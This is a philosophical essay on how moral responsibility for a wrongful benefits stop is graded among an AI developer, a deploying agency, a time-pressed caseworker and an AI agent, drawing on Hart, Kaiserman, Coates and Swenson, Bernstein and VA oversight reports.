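# Graded moral responsibility among humans and AI agents in consequential decisions

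## The people and systems behind one decision

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and an outcome that can make praise, blame or a demand for an explanation appropriate. Most accounts of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), describe human beings whose actions have clear and direct consequences. Decisions that involve artificial intelligence do not fit this description well. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act as well as answer. Its decisions usually also involve a developer (the organisation that trained and released the system), an operator (the organisation that puts it to use) and often a reviewer (a person who must approve or reject what the agent proposes). When a decision harms someone, it is hard to say how responsible each of these parties is, or whether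 the AI system bears any responsibility.

In a hypothetical case, a government agency that pays disability benefits wants to stop paying people who no longer qualify, so it uses an AI agent to read claimants' files and propose which payments to stop. A developer built the model. The agency, as operator, chose it, wrote its instructions and set the workload. The reviewer is a caseworker, and no payment stops until she approves, an arrangement we call final review. She sees 300 proposals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. Two percent of the proposals, or six a day, are wrong. One afternoon she approves a wrongful stop, and a family can't pay its rent and loses its home.

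People have worked at about the pace of ninety-six seconds per decision. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) investigated a senior employee in Philadelphia who did the last check on disability claims before payment, without an AI agent. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports that the employee handled about 85,300 claims in three years, at 4.7 minutes each, against a national average of about 21 minutes. An internal analysis in 2024 found that the employee made a decision every one to three minutes. At the national average, the caseworker's 300 files would take her 105 hours.

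Government agencies already use AI in decisions of this kind. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, uses it to evaluate requests to approve certain treatments in advance. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report delays and denials of care in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. They write for an advocacy group that sued the government for the records. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), employees say that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, Hogan (2026) reports in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*. According to U.S. Medicine, a VA official assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, an assurance the caseworker's agency could also truthfully give.

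### Senses of the word

The question "Who is responsible for the lost home?" has several answers because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished them in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He said the winter storms were responsible, and storms can be responsible in this causal sense. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies most of Hart's list to AI, and its version fits the benefits agency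 if the categories are split a little further.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to bringing an outcome about. Porter and colleagues require only that a party be a cause, not the only or most important one. They suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The developer's release of the model, the agency's decision to use it for stopping payments, the agent's mistaken proposal and the caseworker's approval belong to such a set, along with many background conditions. Without any one of these four, the rest would not suffice, so all four parties are causally responsible. By the same test, so is the landlord who evicted the family, though it would be odd to start the inquiry with him.

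Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. The caseworker's duty is to check each proposal before approving it, the agency's is to run the scheme lawfully, and the developer's is presumably to test what it sells. On Porter and colleagues' account, the AI agent has tasks but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. A party can have role responsibility without having caused any harm. A colleague with the same job who catches every error in her own files has the same duty as the caseworker. It also matters whether the duty was reasonable to assign. Porter and colleagues ask, among other things, whether the person can practically carry it out and whether it conflicts with her other tasks. The caseworker's duty to check every file seems to conflict with having to clear 300 a day.

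Moral responsibility requires more than causing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but their moral responsibility for it is doubtful. A clerk at the agency would be in the same position if their scanner dropped a page from the family's medical report without showing an error.

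Blameworthiness also requires a wrong or a failure of duty. Suppose the proposal had been correct because the claimant had recovered and the law required the payment to stop, but the family still lost its home. The caseworker would have acted knowingly and could have foreseen the hardship, so it would make sense to ask her why she did it, and she would have a good answer. She would be morally responsible but not blameworthy, which must be fairly common in an agency that regularly stops payments.

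Answerability here means owing others an explanation, which is the plainest of the several incompatible ways philosophers use the term. Discussions of responsibility tend to neglect it in favor of blame, and Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that is a mistake. On his view, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to offer a justification or an excuse for oneself, even a bad one, and the kind that brings blame and punishment gets its deeper importance from that ability. Someone can also owe an explanation without having caused anything. A director who joined the agency the morning after the wrongful stop did nothing to bring it about, but the family can reasonably demand an explanation from her. It also matters who receives the explanation. The caseworker explains herself to her manager every week, but the family may never learn her name. *Bad, mad, and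 cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, draws on a declaration by the philosopher Shannon Vallor that treats responsibility as a relationship with particular people.

Liability is having to bear a cost, such as compensation or punishment. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs of its employees, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the party that pays need not have helped cause the harm. Liability can also miss parties that did do something wrong. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone was held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although investigators had documented engineering failures there. In the caseworker's case, if the family sues, the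 caseworker could be held liable because their name is on the approval.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person who causes a harm is morally responsible for it if and only if she meets both a control condition and an epistemic condition. The control condition is that she had enough control over what she did. The epistemic condition is that she knew, or should have known, what might follow.

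One traditional reading of control is that the person could have done otherwise. Many philosophers now look instead at how the action came about, and require reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act on them. The most influential version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility credits to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, locates this ability in the psychological process behind the action. A hypnotised person does not meet this requirement because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. The process need not respond to every good reason, but its responses must form an intelligible pattern, and some of the reasons it responds to must be moral ones.

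The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the epistemic condition with John, who presses a wall button. The button starts a treadmill under Mary, who falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameworthy only if he was aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what could come of it, and that he had an alternative. Philosophers dispute all four. On consequences, some require John to have foreseen that kind of injury, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ignorance does not always excuse him, since most would still blame John if he thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the manual unread.

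The caseworker can reject any proposal. She could spend twenty minutes on any one file but not on all of them, so over the day she loses most of her control over each. If the agency has told her the error rate, she knows that about six of today's proposals are wrong, but not which ones. When she approves the stop that ruins the family, she doesn't know that she is cutting off someone who still qualifies. Perhaps she could have found out with more time. But while John caused his own ignorance, the agency largely caused hers by setting the workload. That seems to excuse her in part and to count against the agency. It doesn't clear her completely, since she might have protested, or slowed down and taken the consequences.

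She may not understand the tool either. Judges in several US states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing describes a 2016 investigation which showed that these judges did not fully understand how the software calculated the scores, partly because it was proprietary.

The agency appears to meet both conditions best. It can hire more caseworkers, lower the quota or switch the agent off. It may not know about this family, but it can know how many wrongful stops to expect and how long a proper check takes. An organisation may not use such knowledge, however. In Philadelphia, a district director told the head of the office in 2023 that so many authorisations were "not physically possible" if the employee was really doing the job. The office's leaders continued to support the arrangement. According to VA OIG, the employee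 supplied more than 35% of the office's completions goal each year, a figure that counted in executives' own performance standards. The employee also met the individual quality target throughout, but the checks covered less than 1% of the work. The inspectors drew their own sample of 32 decisions and found at least one error in 27 of them, ranging from wrong payments to procedural slips that did not directly affect anyone's benefits.

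The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. It has much less control over what customers do with the model, and people regularly use technology in ways its designers did not foresee. The developer surely knows that the model makes mistakes, but it can't list them in advance because a machine-learning system has no complete set of instructions that someone could read. Whether the developer should have foreseen that an agency would allow 96 seconds per file probably depends on what it asked the agency before the sale.

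The AI agent differs from the others involved in the decision. If it is given a different medical report, it may well propose something different, which looks a little like responding to reasons. Porter and colleagues deny that this kind of responsiveness amounts to moral agency, because they think AI systems act involuntarily and cannot choose to do otherwise. Their view was dominant among philosophers when they wrote, though some dispute it.

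So none of the four cleanly fits the two conditions. A similar problem arose in the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, contributing to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Some philosophers go further and argue that AI can create a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible for a harm that someone would normally be responsible for.

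### What agents can do in late 2026

Apart from its faults, a radiation machine does what its operator sets it to do. AI agents with access to tools can pursue complex goals for long periods without anyone directing each step. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe systems that retrieve information, draw inferences from it, remember it and act on it. They insist on separating recommendations from decisions, and decisions from their execution. At the benefits agency, such an agent could open a file, compare the medical evidence with the rules, write up its reasons and draft the letter to the claimant. With access to the payment system, it could also stop the payments. So the agent's recommendation is separate from the decision because the agency chose to have a caseworker decide, and the agency could remove her from the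 process.

The VA already uses a much simpler technology, a system of fixed rules, to grant some death benefits to veterans' survivors with no human involved. The system passes any claim it cannot grant to staff. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the system made 8,100 automated decisions in a year. At least 8,000 had some legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or the letter, and at least 2% led to improper payments, although the evidence supported granting the benefit in most cases. Congress had asked the VA to plan for automation that "should not be end-to-end", but the VA's plan did not fully explain that this system was end-to-end. Speed is a strong reason to automate. The VA has cut its claims backlog by more than 70%, and insiders told The War Horse that automation was part of the reason, along with hiring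 and overtime.

Keeping the caseworker also poses a problem. Suppose the agent improves until it is right more often than she is when they disagree. Overruling it on her own judgment is then more likely to add a mistake than to remove one. If she learns this and stops overruling it, she still approves every file, but it is no longer clear what her approval contributes.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) says that when a harm involves developers, deployers and users, spreading responsibility among them "does not dissolve responsibility; it grades it." People do speak of being more or less to blame, and control and knowledge both seem to come in degrees. But this leaves open what the grades measure, and whether a larger share for the agency means a smaller one for the caseworker. How is responsibility for the lost home graded among the developer, the agency, the caseworker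 and the AI agent? Does the caseworker's approval still mean anything when the AI agent judges better than she does?

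## What makes someone more or less responsible

According to the philosopher Alex Kaiserman, a person's responsibility for an outcome varies along three dimensions: how much their act contributed to causing it, how freely they acted, and how well they could have foreseen it. The last two are the control and epistemic conditions, treated as matters of degree. Someone who entirely lacks one of the three, like a kleptomaniac who steals compulsively, is not responsible, however much they have of the other two.

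Suppose the caseworker's agency required two caseworkers to approve every stop, and a colleague approved this one too. The caseworker still reads the same file with the same care and knows the same things, but her approval is no longer enough on its own. On Kaiserman's view, she is less responsible than before because her act is a smaller part of what caused the outcome.

Now go back to a single approval and vary how free it was. On one version of the afternoon she weighs the evidence and concludes, wrongly, that the claimant has recovered. On another she has a fever, and after hours of clicking she approves files almost before she has read them. Reasons do less to produce her approval on the second version, so she acts less freely. (If she could have gone home sick at noon, she may still be responsible through that earlier choice, as drunk drivers are for crashes they can no longer prevent.)

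Her foresight can vary too. The agency may have told her that the AI agent never makes mistakes, or that 2% of its proposals are wrong, or the file may show that a page of the medical report is missing. Kaiserman thinks she need not have foreseen this family's eviction to be responsible for it. It is arguably enough that she knew, or should have known, that approving carried a large enough risk of that kind of outcome. Whether 2% is large enough seems to depend on how many files one counts. It looks small for a single file, but the agency's decisions cover all the files handled over days and years.

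These comparisons are easy because only one thing changes in each. The caseworker and the agency differ in several ways at once, and the three dimensions include no rule for weighing foresight against causal contribution.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of reasons-responsiveness is a threshold, which a person either meets or doesn't. It has two parts, receptivity (recognising reasons) and reactivity (acting on them). To apply it, we hold fixed the process that actually produced the act and ask what that process would do in other situations. Receptivity must follow an intelligible pattern. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but sees nothing wrong with $2,000 has not grasped the reason. Reactivity is a much weaker requirement. The process needs to react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible situation,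 though some philosophers want more than one.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, turn this threshold into a scale. In their main example, two friends each promise to pick you up at the airport and fail to come. Marcia, who has serious but not debilitating depression, had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas was watching a favorite movie. Both meet the threshold, since either would have left the apartment to escape a fire or collect a million dollars. But Marcia would have needed a reason about that strong, while Thomas might have come if he had merely been watching something duller.

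To measure the difference, Coates and Swenson borrow the idea of possible worlds, complete ways things might have been, from David Lewis's work on counterfactuals. A world is nearer the more it resembles ours. On their account, a person is more reactive, and more responsible, the nearer the closest world in which the same process responds to a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Resemblance depends on which facts differ, not just how many. A world with one more blade of grass on someone's lawn is very near, while a world in which gravity briefly fails and saves a falling climber is remote, even if it matches ours in most other respects. Coates and Swenson offer no full theory of resemblance, but they think the intuitive notion is good enough.

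Suppose the caseworker notices that the medical report contradicts the proposal, but approves it anyway to keep up with her queue. Her responsibility is high if a slightly shorter queue would have led her to reject it, because she was close to responding to the contradiction. It is lower if she would have rejected the proposal only after a call from a journalist about that file.

People who are equally reactive to reasons can still differ in how receptive they are to them. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each robbed a convenience store, and each would have refrained if they had noticed the security cameras. They are about equally reactive, yet Alexandra seems less responsible. Coates and Swenson explain this by her weaker grasp of moral reasons. A person can be less receptive because she recognises a narrower range of reasons, or because the reasons she recognises form a less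 coherent pattern. A new caseworker may not know that a certain illness comes and goes, and so may not see last year's relapse as a reason to keep paying. Having only ninety-six seconds probably narrows the range for an experienced caseworker too, since she can respond only to what she has had time to read.

On this scale, greater contempt can make someone less responsible. A caseworker might have such contempt for claimants that almost nothing would make her reject a stop. Because the worlds in which she responds are remote, she counts as less responsible than a colleague who merely felt lazy. Coates and Swenson discuss a similar objection about racists. They answer that if someone dulled her own sense of these reasons through choices she made while she could still see them, her responsibility is not much reduced. Where upbringing or culture explains the blindness, they accept that responsibility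 is reduced. They think a racist in the antebellum South was blameworthy, but less so than a racist today. Anyone who thinks contempt makes an act worse, wherever the contempt came from, will want a different scale.

Kaiserman's objection is more general. It builds on cases that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969 to show that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. Suppose the caseworker approves the stop without hesitating. Unknown to her, a supervisor is watching her screen and would have talked her out of any rejection, but never needs to speak. The supervisor's presence means that the nearest world in which the caseworker rejects the stop is further away. But it did not influence her decision, so the caseworker's responsibility should be the same.

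One reply is that she could have done otherwise in some other sense of "could". Kaiserman argues in *Alternative possibilities in context* that this reply fails. Whatever sense the defender picks, a critic can describe someone who can't do otherwise in that sense because of some obstacle, but the obstacle plays no part in what she does because she acts for ordinary reasons of her own.

Coates and Swenson anticipate such cases in a note, where they say that only the chain of causes leading to the act matters when comparing worlds. An idle supervisor is not part of that chain. This probably resolves the supervisor case, but it is a significant concession, because which possibilities count now depends on the actual history of the act.

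Kaiserman starts from that history and holds that an act is free to the extent that it was caused by reasons for it and by the absence of reasons against it. The point about absences comes from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. A careful caseworker approves a correct stop partly because the file contains no contrary medical report. A careless one would have approved it even with such a report in plain view, so the report's absence is not among the causes of her approval. She is less sensitive to reasons, although both make the same decision. The practical difference between the accounts may be small, since the obvious way to tell the two caseworkers apart is to put a contrary report in a file and see what each does.

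### When doing the right thing is hard

People often blame someone less for failing at something difficult. Coates and Swenson also explain this by distance, saying that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia because the nearest world in which she keeps it is more remote. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, disagrees. She argues that even a very fine measure of reasons-responsiveness cannot capture difficulty, and that the blame a person deserves can depend on how difficult the right act was and how much sacrifice it required.

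Time pressure can make the caseworker's task hard even if her ability to respond to reasons is perfectly good, because she can't tell which files need more time. A possible world in which she gives the family's file twenty minutes looks very near, since she would still have about 92 seconds for each of the other 299. But she didn't know that this was the file that needed it. If she gave twenty minutes each to ten files picked at random, she would have 58 seconds for each of the rest, and even if she caught every error in those ten, she would find one wrong proposal every five days on average.

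Coates and Swenson could reply that the relevant world is one in which she has some reason to single out this file, and that this world is further away. I don't think— 

and Nelkin presumably wouldn't either — that this reply works for sacrifice. At twenty minutes a file the caseworker would finish 24 files a day out of 300, and she might well lose her job. A very conscientious person might be quite ready to accept that, so the world in which she slows down would be near. It would still be a lot to ask of her.

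Hartford (2022) has another explanation in *Difficulty & quality of will*. She thinks difficulty reduces blame only when it weakens the evidence that the person cared too little. Someone who misses a friend's piano recital because of a snowstorm may still care enough about the friend, but someone who skips it on a mild evening because they find supporting friends tedious does not, even if going would have taken real effort. Similarly, a load of 300 files a day may partly excuse the caseworker, but finding claimants tedious does not.

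Others can also expect more concern from people in some jobs. Hartford mentions the police officer who waited outside during a school shooting in Florida. Many people condemned him, although going in would have risked his life. Checking files is the caseworker's job, so a claimant can expect more concern from her than from a stranger. A poor performance review would be a small loss for her compared with a family losing its home, but losing her own income would be a larger one.

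Some philosophers go further and deny that difficulty affects blameworthiness. They treat difficulty as imperfect evidence of what a person deserves, though it may still bear on whether others should express blame. Suppose two caseworkers care equally about claimants and miss the same error, but one handles 300 files a day and the other handles 30. Nelkin's view allows that the one with 300 files deserves less blame. If blameworthiness depends only on how much they care, they deserve the same blame, and the workload just makes it harder for others to tell how much they care.

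### Whether causes come in degrees

The causal dimension is the most disputed of the three. In 1985, Michael Zimmerman denied that causal contribution comes in degrees. An assassin's shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as there being no wall in the way and no bulletproof vest on the victim. If the victim is so hardy that a second assassin's bullet is also needed, Zimmerman counts that bullet as one more such condition and sees no reason to think the first assassin less responsible. The caseworker's approval likewise needed both a working payment system and the AI agent's proposal, and by Zimmerman's reasoning neither makes her contribution smaller.

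Kaiserman replies that the payment system is a background condition and the proposal is a cause. When people ask who is responsible for something, they take what is normal or proper as given and look for causes among the rest. Like Porter and colleagues, he treats a cause as a necessary member of a set of factors that together suffice for the outcome. Something either is a cause or isn't, but causes can contribute more or less to making the set sufficient, just as co-authors can contribute more or less to a book. He uses probabilities to make this degree of contribution precise.

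What people consider normal strongly affects what they see as the cause. If the agency treats a 2% error rate as normal and relies on its caseworkers to catch the errors, her failure to catch one stands out as the cause. If everyone expects approval at this speed, the wrong proposal stands out instead. Kaiserman accepts that such expectations affect which causal claim people are making, but thinks the facts that make the claim true need not depend on those expectations.

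The dispute also affects who pays. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) notes that tort law, under which people sue for compensation, usually holds a defendant liable for all of a loss or none of it. He would make defendants liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein finds it plausible that moral responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but she doubts that anyone has a good account of causal contribution. Her puzzle compares two pairs of assassins. In each pair, both assassins shoot and the victim dies. Either bullet would have been enough to kill the first victim, but the second was hardier and it took both. The same thing could happen at two benefits offices, each with two caseworkers who approve wrongly stopping a payment. One office needs only one approval to stop a payment, and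 the other needs two.

If causing an outcome means producing it, each caseworker produced all of it where one approval was enough, but only part of it where the office required two. So each seems more responsible in the office that required one. If causing an outcome means that it depends on what one does, each seems more responsible in the office that required two, because either caseworker could have saved the family by refusing. Neither could have done so where one approval was enough. Bernstein does not choose between these readings because she sees no principled rule for choosing. Kaiserman favors the first reading. An agency deciding how many approvals to require might reasonably care more about the second, since it wants a refusal to make a difference.

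Bernstein then argues that the leading theories of causation can't supply the degrees that moral judgment needs:

- On theories that treat causation as a transfer of energy, a soldier who dances on a launch button would be more of a cause than one who presses a second, equally necessary button. Intuitively she isn't.
- On the simple counterfactual theory, an outcome either depends on an act or it doesn't, so there are no degrees to find.
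- Lewis's later theory measures how far changes in the cause would alter whether, when and how the effect happens. This allows degrees, but it ranks a scientist who put a weapon on its launch pad for testing above the politician who broke into the controls and launched it.
- Interventionist theories, which ask what would change if one altered a single factor, do better. Bernstein thinks this is largely because people build their own judgments about norms into the models.

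Omissions are harder still, and much of what the developer and the agency did wrong may be omissions, such as tests they didn't run or staff they didn't hire. In one of Bernstein's examples, Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $300 each and two owe him $500 each. None pays, and he becomes homeless. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible, but she finds no leading theory of causation that explains the difference.

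Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, accepts that causation has degrees but argues that moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving praise or blame, depends only on factors internal to the agent, such as control and awareness, and not on causal contribution. This would remove a kind of luck that Bernstein's principle allows, where a caseworker's share of responsibility depends on how many approvals the office happens to require. The view is attractive for blame, but it can't settle how much compensation each party owes. If Demirtas is right, the caseworker and the agency can be compared only on control and foresight, and the agency seems to have more of both.

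### More responsible but less to blame

Even a complete measure of responsibility would not settle how much blame someone deserves. Kaiserman imagines a trolley network operator who is fully informed and in full control of herself. She diverts a runaway trolley from a hundred people toward one, who dies. He holds her responsible for the death, but thinks she deserves praise for making a terrible decision correctly. He also considers two assassins who shoot a victim so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. On his view, each is less responsible for the death than an assassin whose bullet was enough, but may be just as blameworthy, since neither knew that it would take two bullets.

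How much blame a person deserves also depends on her duties and how strong they are. Coates and Swenson infer that Marcia is less blameworthy than Thomas because she is less responsible. This inference works because the two had made the same promise. Fischer and Ravizza avoid it by treating responsibility as all-or-nothing and grading only blameworthiness.

The caseworker could face a choice like the trolley operator's. Suppose a hundred families with no other income have new claims in the same queue, and those claims will go unpaid for weeks if she checks every stop properly. She hurries, knowing that some of the stops she approves will be wrong. Her good reason for hurrying does not make her less responsible for the lost home, but it may mean she deserves little or no blame for it. The agency can't use the same defense if it could have hired more caseworkers.

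## Whether responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided

People talk about sharing, shifting or apportioning responsibility as if there were a set quantity of it. On that view, if the agency is largely responsible for the lost home, the caseworker must be less so. Some therapists ask patients who feel guilty about a past event to draw a pie chart and give a slice to everyone who was responsible, so that the patient's own slice comes out smaller than they feared. The same language appears in discussions of AI. According to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, a study from Pusan National University in South Korea argues that when AI causes harm, everyone involved should share responsibility, including the AI system.

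In 1985 Zimmerman warned that talk of sharing responsibility can mislead, because it suggests that there is a fixed amount of it and that each person has less when more people are involved. Kaiserman calls this the pie fallacy. Both philosophers think that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them, a view Kaiserman calls individualism. Other people can still matter, because they can cause those facts. If someone slips you a drug that makes you violent, you aren't responsible for the injuries that follow, because you had no control over what you did. You would be just as free of responsibility if the drug had got into your drink by accident.

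Individualism implies that we could work out how responsible the caseworker is without first working out how responsible the agency is. We would still need to know some of what the agency did, since it set her workload, which affected how much control she had.

### Two assassins and a hardy victim

Kaiserman tests the pie idea on three shootings, two of which come from Bernstein's puzzle. In One Assassin, a single assassin shoots and kills the victim. In Two Assassins, two bullets strike at once and either would have been enough to kill him, which philosophers call overdetermination. In Hardy Victim, it takes both bullets to kill him, which makes it a case of joint causation. The first assassin does the same thing in all three cases, with the same knowledge and intention.

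Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that the first assassin is exactly as responsible in Two Assassins as in One Assassin, and that the second assassin is equally responsible. The first assassin's bullet was enough to kill the victim whether or not anyone else fired. If responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided, he would be less responsible in Two Assassins because he would have to share it. A similar case could arise at the benefits agency. If another office had wrongly stopped the same family's payments on the same afternoon, and either mistake alone would have made the family lose its home, neither office could point to the other's mistake to reduce its own responsibility.

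Zimmerman counts the second bullet in Hardy Victim as a mere condition, while Kaiserman counts it as a cause. So only Kaiserman thinks the first assassin is less responsible there than in One Assassin.

Kaiserman holds that a second assassin makes the first less responsible, but he denies that the two are dividing a fixed amount of responsibility. In support, he changes the case so that the second gun was lying on a shelf and went off by itself, or the second assassin reasonably believed that it was loaded with blanks. Nobody else is then responsible for the death, yet the first bullet contributed no more than before, and the first assassin's responsibility is reduced by the same amount. The total responsibility of everyone involved can be more than one whole, as in Two Assassins, or less than one, as with the gun on the shelf.

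The philosophy department at Indiana University makes a good argument for Zimmerman's side using Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which a village of about 300 people stones one of its members to death. If each villager's blame is proportionate to their causal contribution, and the contributions are equal, each bears only 1/300 of the blame. A murderer could exploit this rule by waiting until a rival falls into a pit and recruiting a million people to drop in one grain of sand each. The department concludes that sharing responsibility does not dilute it, and that everyone who knowingly takes part is fully responsible for the murder. On this view, relying on an accomplice is no different from relying on gravity when you push someone off a cliff.

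This seems a strong objection to dividing blame by causal contribution, but it is weaker against Kaiserman. He can say that each grain did very little to cause the death, but each person who dropped one meant to help kill someone and may deserve as much blame as a lone killer. The objection is most convincing when people knowingly act together, and the developer's engineers and the caseworker have no common plan to take away anyone's home.

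### When one party causes another to act

In the benefits case the parties act in sequence, with the caseworker last. Kaiserman gives an example of such a chain. A man plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, but it fizzles out. Another enemy of the victim walks by and relights it, and the bomb kills the victim. The man who planted the bomb seems much less responsible than if the fuse had burned down the first time. He seems less responsible in the same way if lightning relights the fuse. Lightning can't take over responsibility from anyone, so the passer-by may not have taken over any of the man's responsibility either, though it is natural to describe the case that way.

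Zimmerman agrees that there is nothing special about a second person being involved. He tentatively suggests that the bomber is less responsible because other people's interventions are hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman replies that the death was just as foreseeable, even though the way it came about was not. Someone who shoots a person with a gun that works in an unfamiliar way is no less responsible for the death. Kaiserman thinks the bomber is less responsible because the fuse went out, so lighting it was not enough to cause the death.

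Whether an earlier act was "enough" depends partly on what people consider a normal or proper response to it. If a passenger fears for his life in a recklessly driven car, jumps out and breaks a leg, people tend to hold the driver fully responsible, because the passenger had no reasonable alternative.

Two agencies might use the same model, with one letting the AI agent stop payments by itself and the other requiring a caseworker's approval. If responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided, everyone at the second agency would be less responsible simply because one more person was involved. The agency could reduce its responsibility by hiring a caseworker and reduce it further by hiring five, much as the murderer could by recruiting helpers.

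On Kaiserman's view, how much the caseworker's review reduces the agency's responsibility depends on what she does and what one could expect of her. If she has twenty minutes for the file and approves the proposal even though the medical report plainly contradicts it, that is not a normal response to a wrong proposal. The agency's arrangements were therefore not enough to cause the harm without her lapse, and the agency is less responsible than it would have been with no reviewer. If she has 96 seconds and the contradiction is on page forty, one would expect almost anyone in her position to approve. The arrangements are then nearly enough to cause the harm by themselves, so her presence reduces the agency's responsibility very little.

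The answer may be different for the developer. If it sold the model on the understanding that someone would check every proposal properly, the agency's 96-second reviews were not a normal use of the model. The way the agency arranged the review would then make the developer less responsible, even if the caseworker did as well as anyone could.

A reviewer can also reduce the number of harms. If she catches four of the six wrong proposals in a day, four families keep their payments, and the agency is responsible for two wrongful stops rather than six. This is a good reason to have her there, but it doesn't make the agency any less responsible for the two she missed.

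The agency's influence might also reduce the caseworker's responsibility. Kaiserman considers a villain who sends a runaway trolley toward ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it onto a track where it will kill the villain's enemy. Some philosophers say that responsibility shifts from the bystander to the villain. Kaiserman disagrees, because the bystander acts for the same reason he would if the trolley had run away by accident. He is responsible for the death in both cases. If the villain hypnotises him into diverting the trolley, his reasons play no part and he isn't responsible. If it takes both a moral reason and some hypnotic suggestion to make him act, he is partly responsible.

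Software can influence a caseworker in both ways. A proposal that misdescribes the medical evidence gives her a false reason to approve. Her ignorance may excuse her, but she is still acting on reasons. A screen that preselects "approve" and moves to the next file at a keystroke may lead her to approve with her reasons playing hardly any part. As the screen explains more of what she does and her reasons explain less, the designer's contribution increases and her responsibility decreases. Although responsibility seems to move from her to the designer, exhaustion that had the same effect on her would reduce her responsibility just as much without necessarily making anyone else more responsible.

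Pressure from a manager is harder to classify. A caseworker told she will lose her job if she misses her quota might weigh the threat and decide to give in, or might panic and stop thinking about the files. Kaiserman accepts that we may often lack the evidence to tell which happened.

### When a group causes the harm

So far the agency has counted as a single party, but it consists of people. Some philosophers think that an organisation can be an agent with beliefs and intentions beyond those of its members. Kaiserman grants this for the sake of argument and asks whether a member is less responsible for a harm because the group is responsible too. He imagines a terrorist who kills someone to further his organisation's aims, without its direction or encouragement. In a second version, the organisation has recently expelled him without his knowledge. On some views the organisation is responsible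 for the killing only in the first version. But it is hard to see how an expulsion he doesn't know about could change how responsible he is.

Some philosophers still want to distribute a group's responsibility among its members, because they worry about cases where the group is responsible and no member is. One example is the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open. Nearly two hundred people died. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees of the operating company with manslaughter, but a judge threw out the cases, which depended on whether it was obvious to the defendants that the ferry might sail with its doors open. There had been earlier incidents, but communication within the company was so poor that nobody could prove the defendants knew about them.

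Kaiserman suggests looking for an earlier failure. The people who failed to set up proper reporting may be responsible for the deaths because of that failure, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the decision to drink. At the benefits agency, the same reasoning would point to whoever set the workload, and perhaps to whoever saw the error figures and did nothing. If there is no such person, Kaiserman sees no need to assign the group's responsibility to its members.

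Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, offer a way for membership to increase what a person is to blame for. They distinguish the scope of someone's blame, meaning what she is to blame for, from its degree, meaning how much she is to blame for it. They consider three principles for scope:

- Under the Portion Principle, each member is to blame only for her own contribution, and the contributions do not overlap.
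- Under the Overlap Principle, each is to blame for her own contribution and for some of what others contributed.
- Under the Full Scope Principle, each is to blame for everything the group did.

Which principle applies depends on how closely connected the members are. Collins and de Haan look at whether the members share an intention, how much they influence one another, and how far they have common knowledge of both, meaning that each knows that the others know. The Portion Principle applies when none of these is present, and the Full Scope Principle applies only when the connection is as close as possible.

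Suppose two caseworkers agree to approve everything on Friday afternoons without reading it. Each encourages the other, and both know exactly what is going on. If each approves three wrongful stops, each may be to blame for all six. Listing the stops each is to blame for would then give twelve entries in total, although there were only six wrongful stops.

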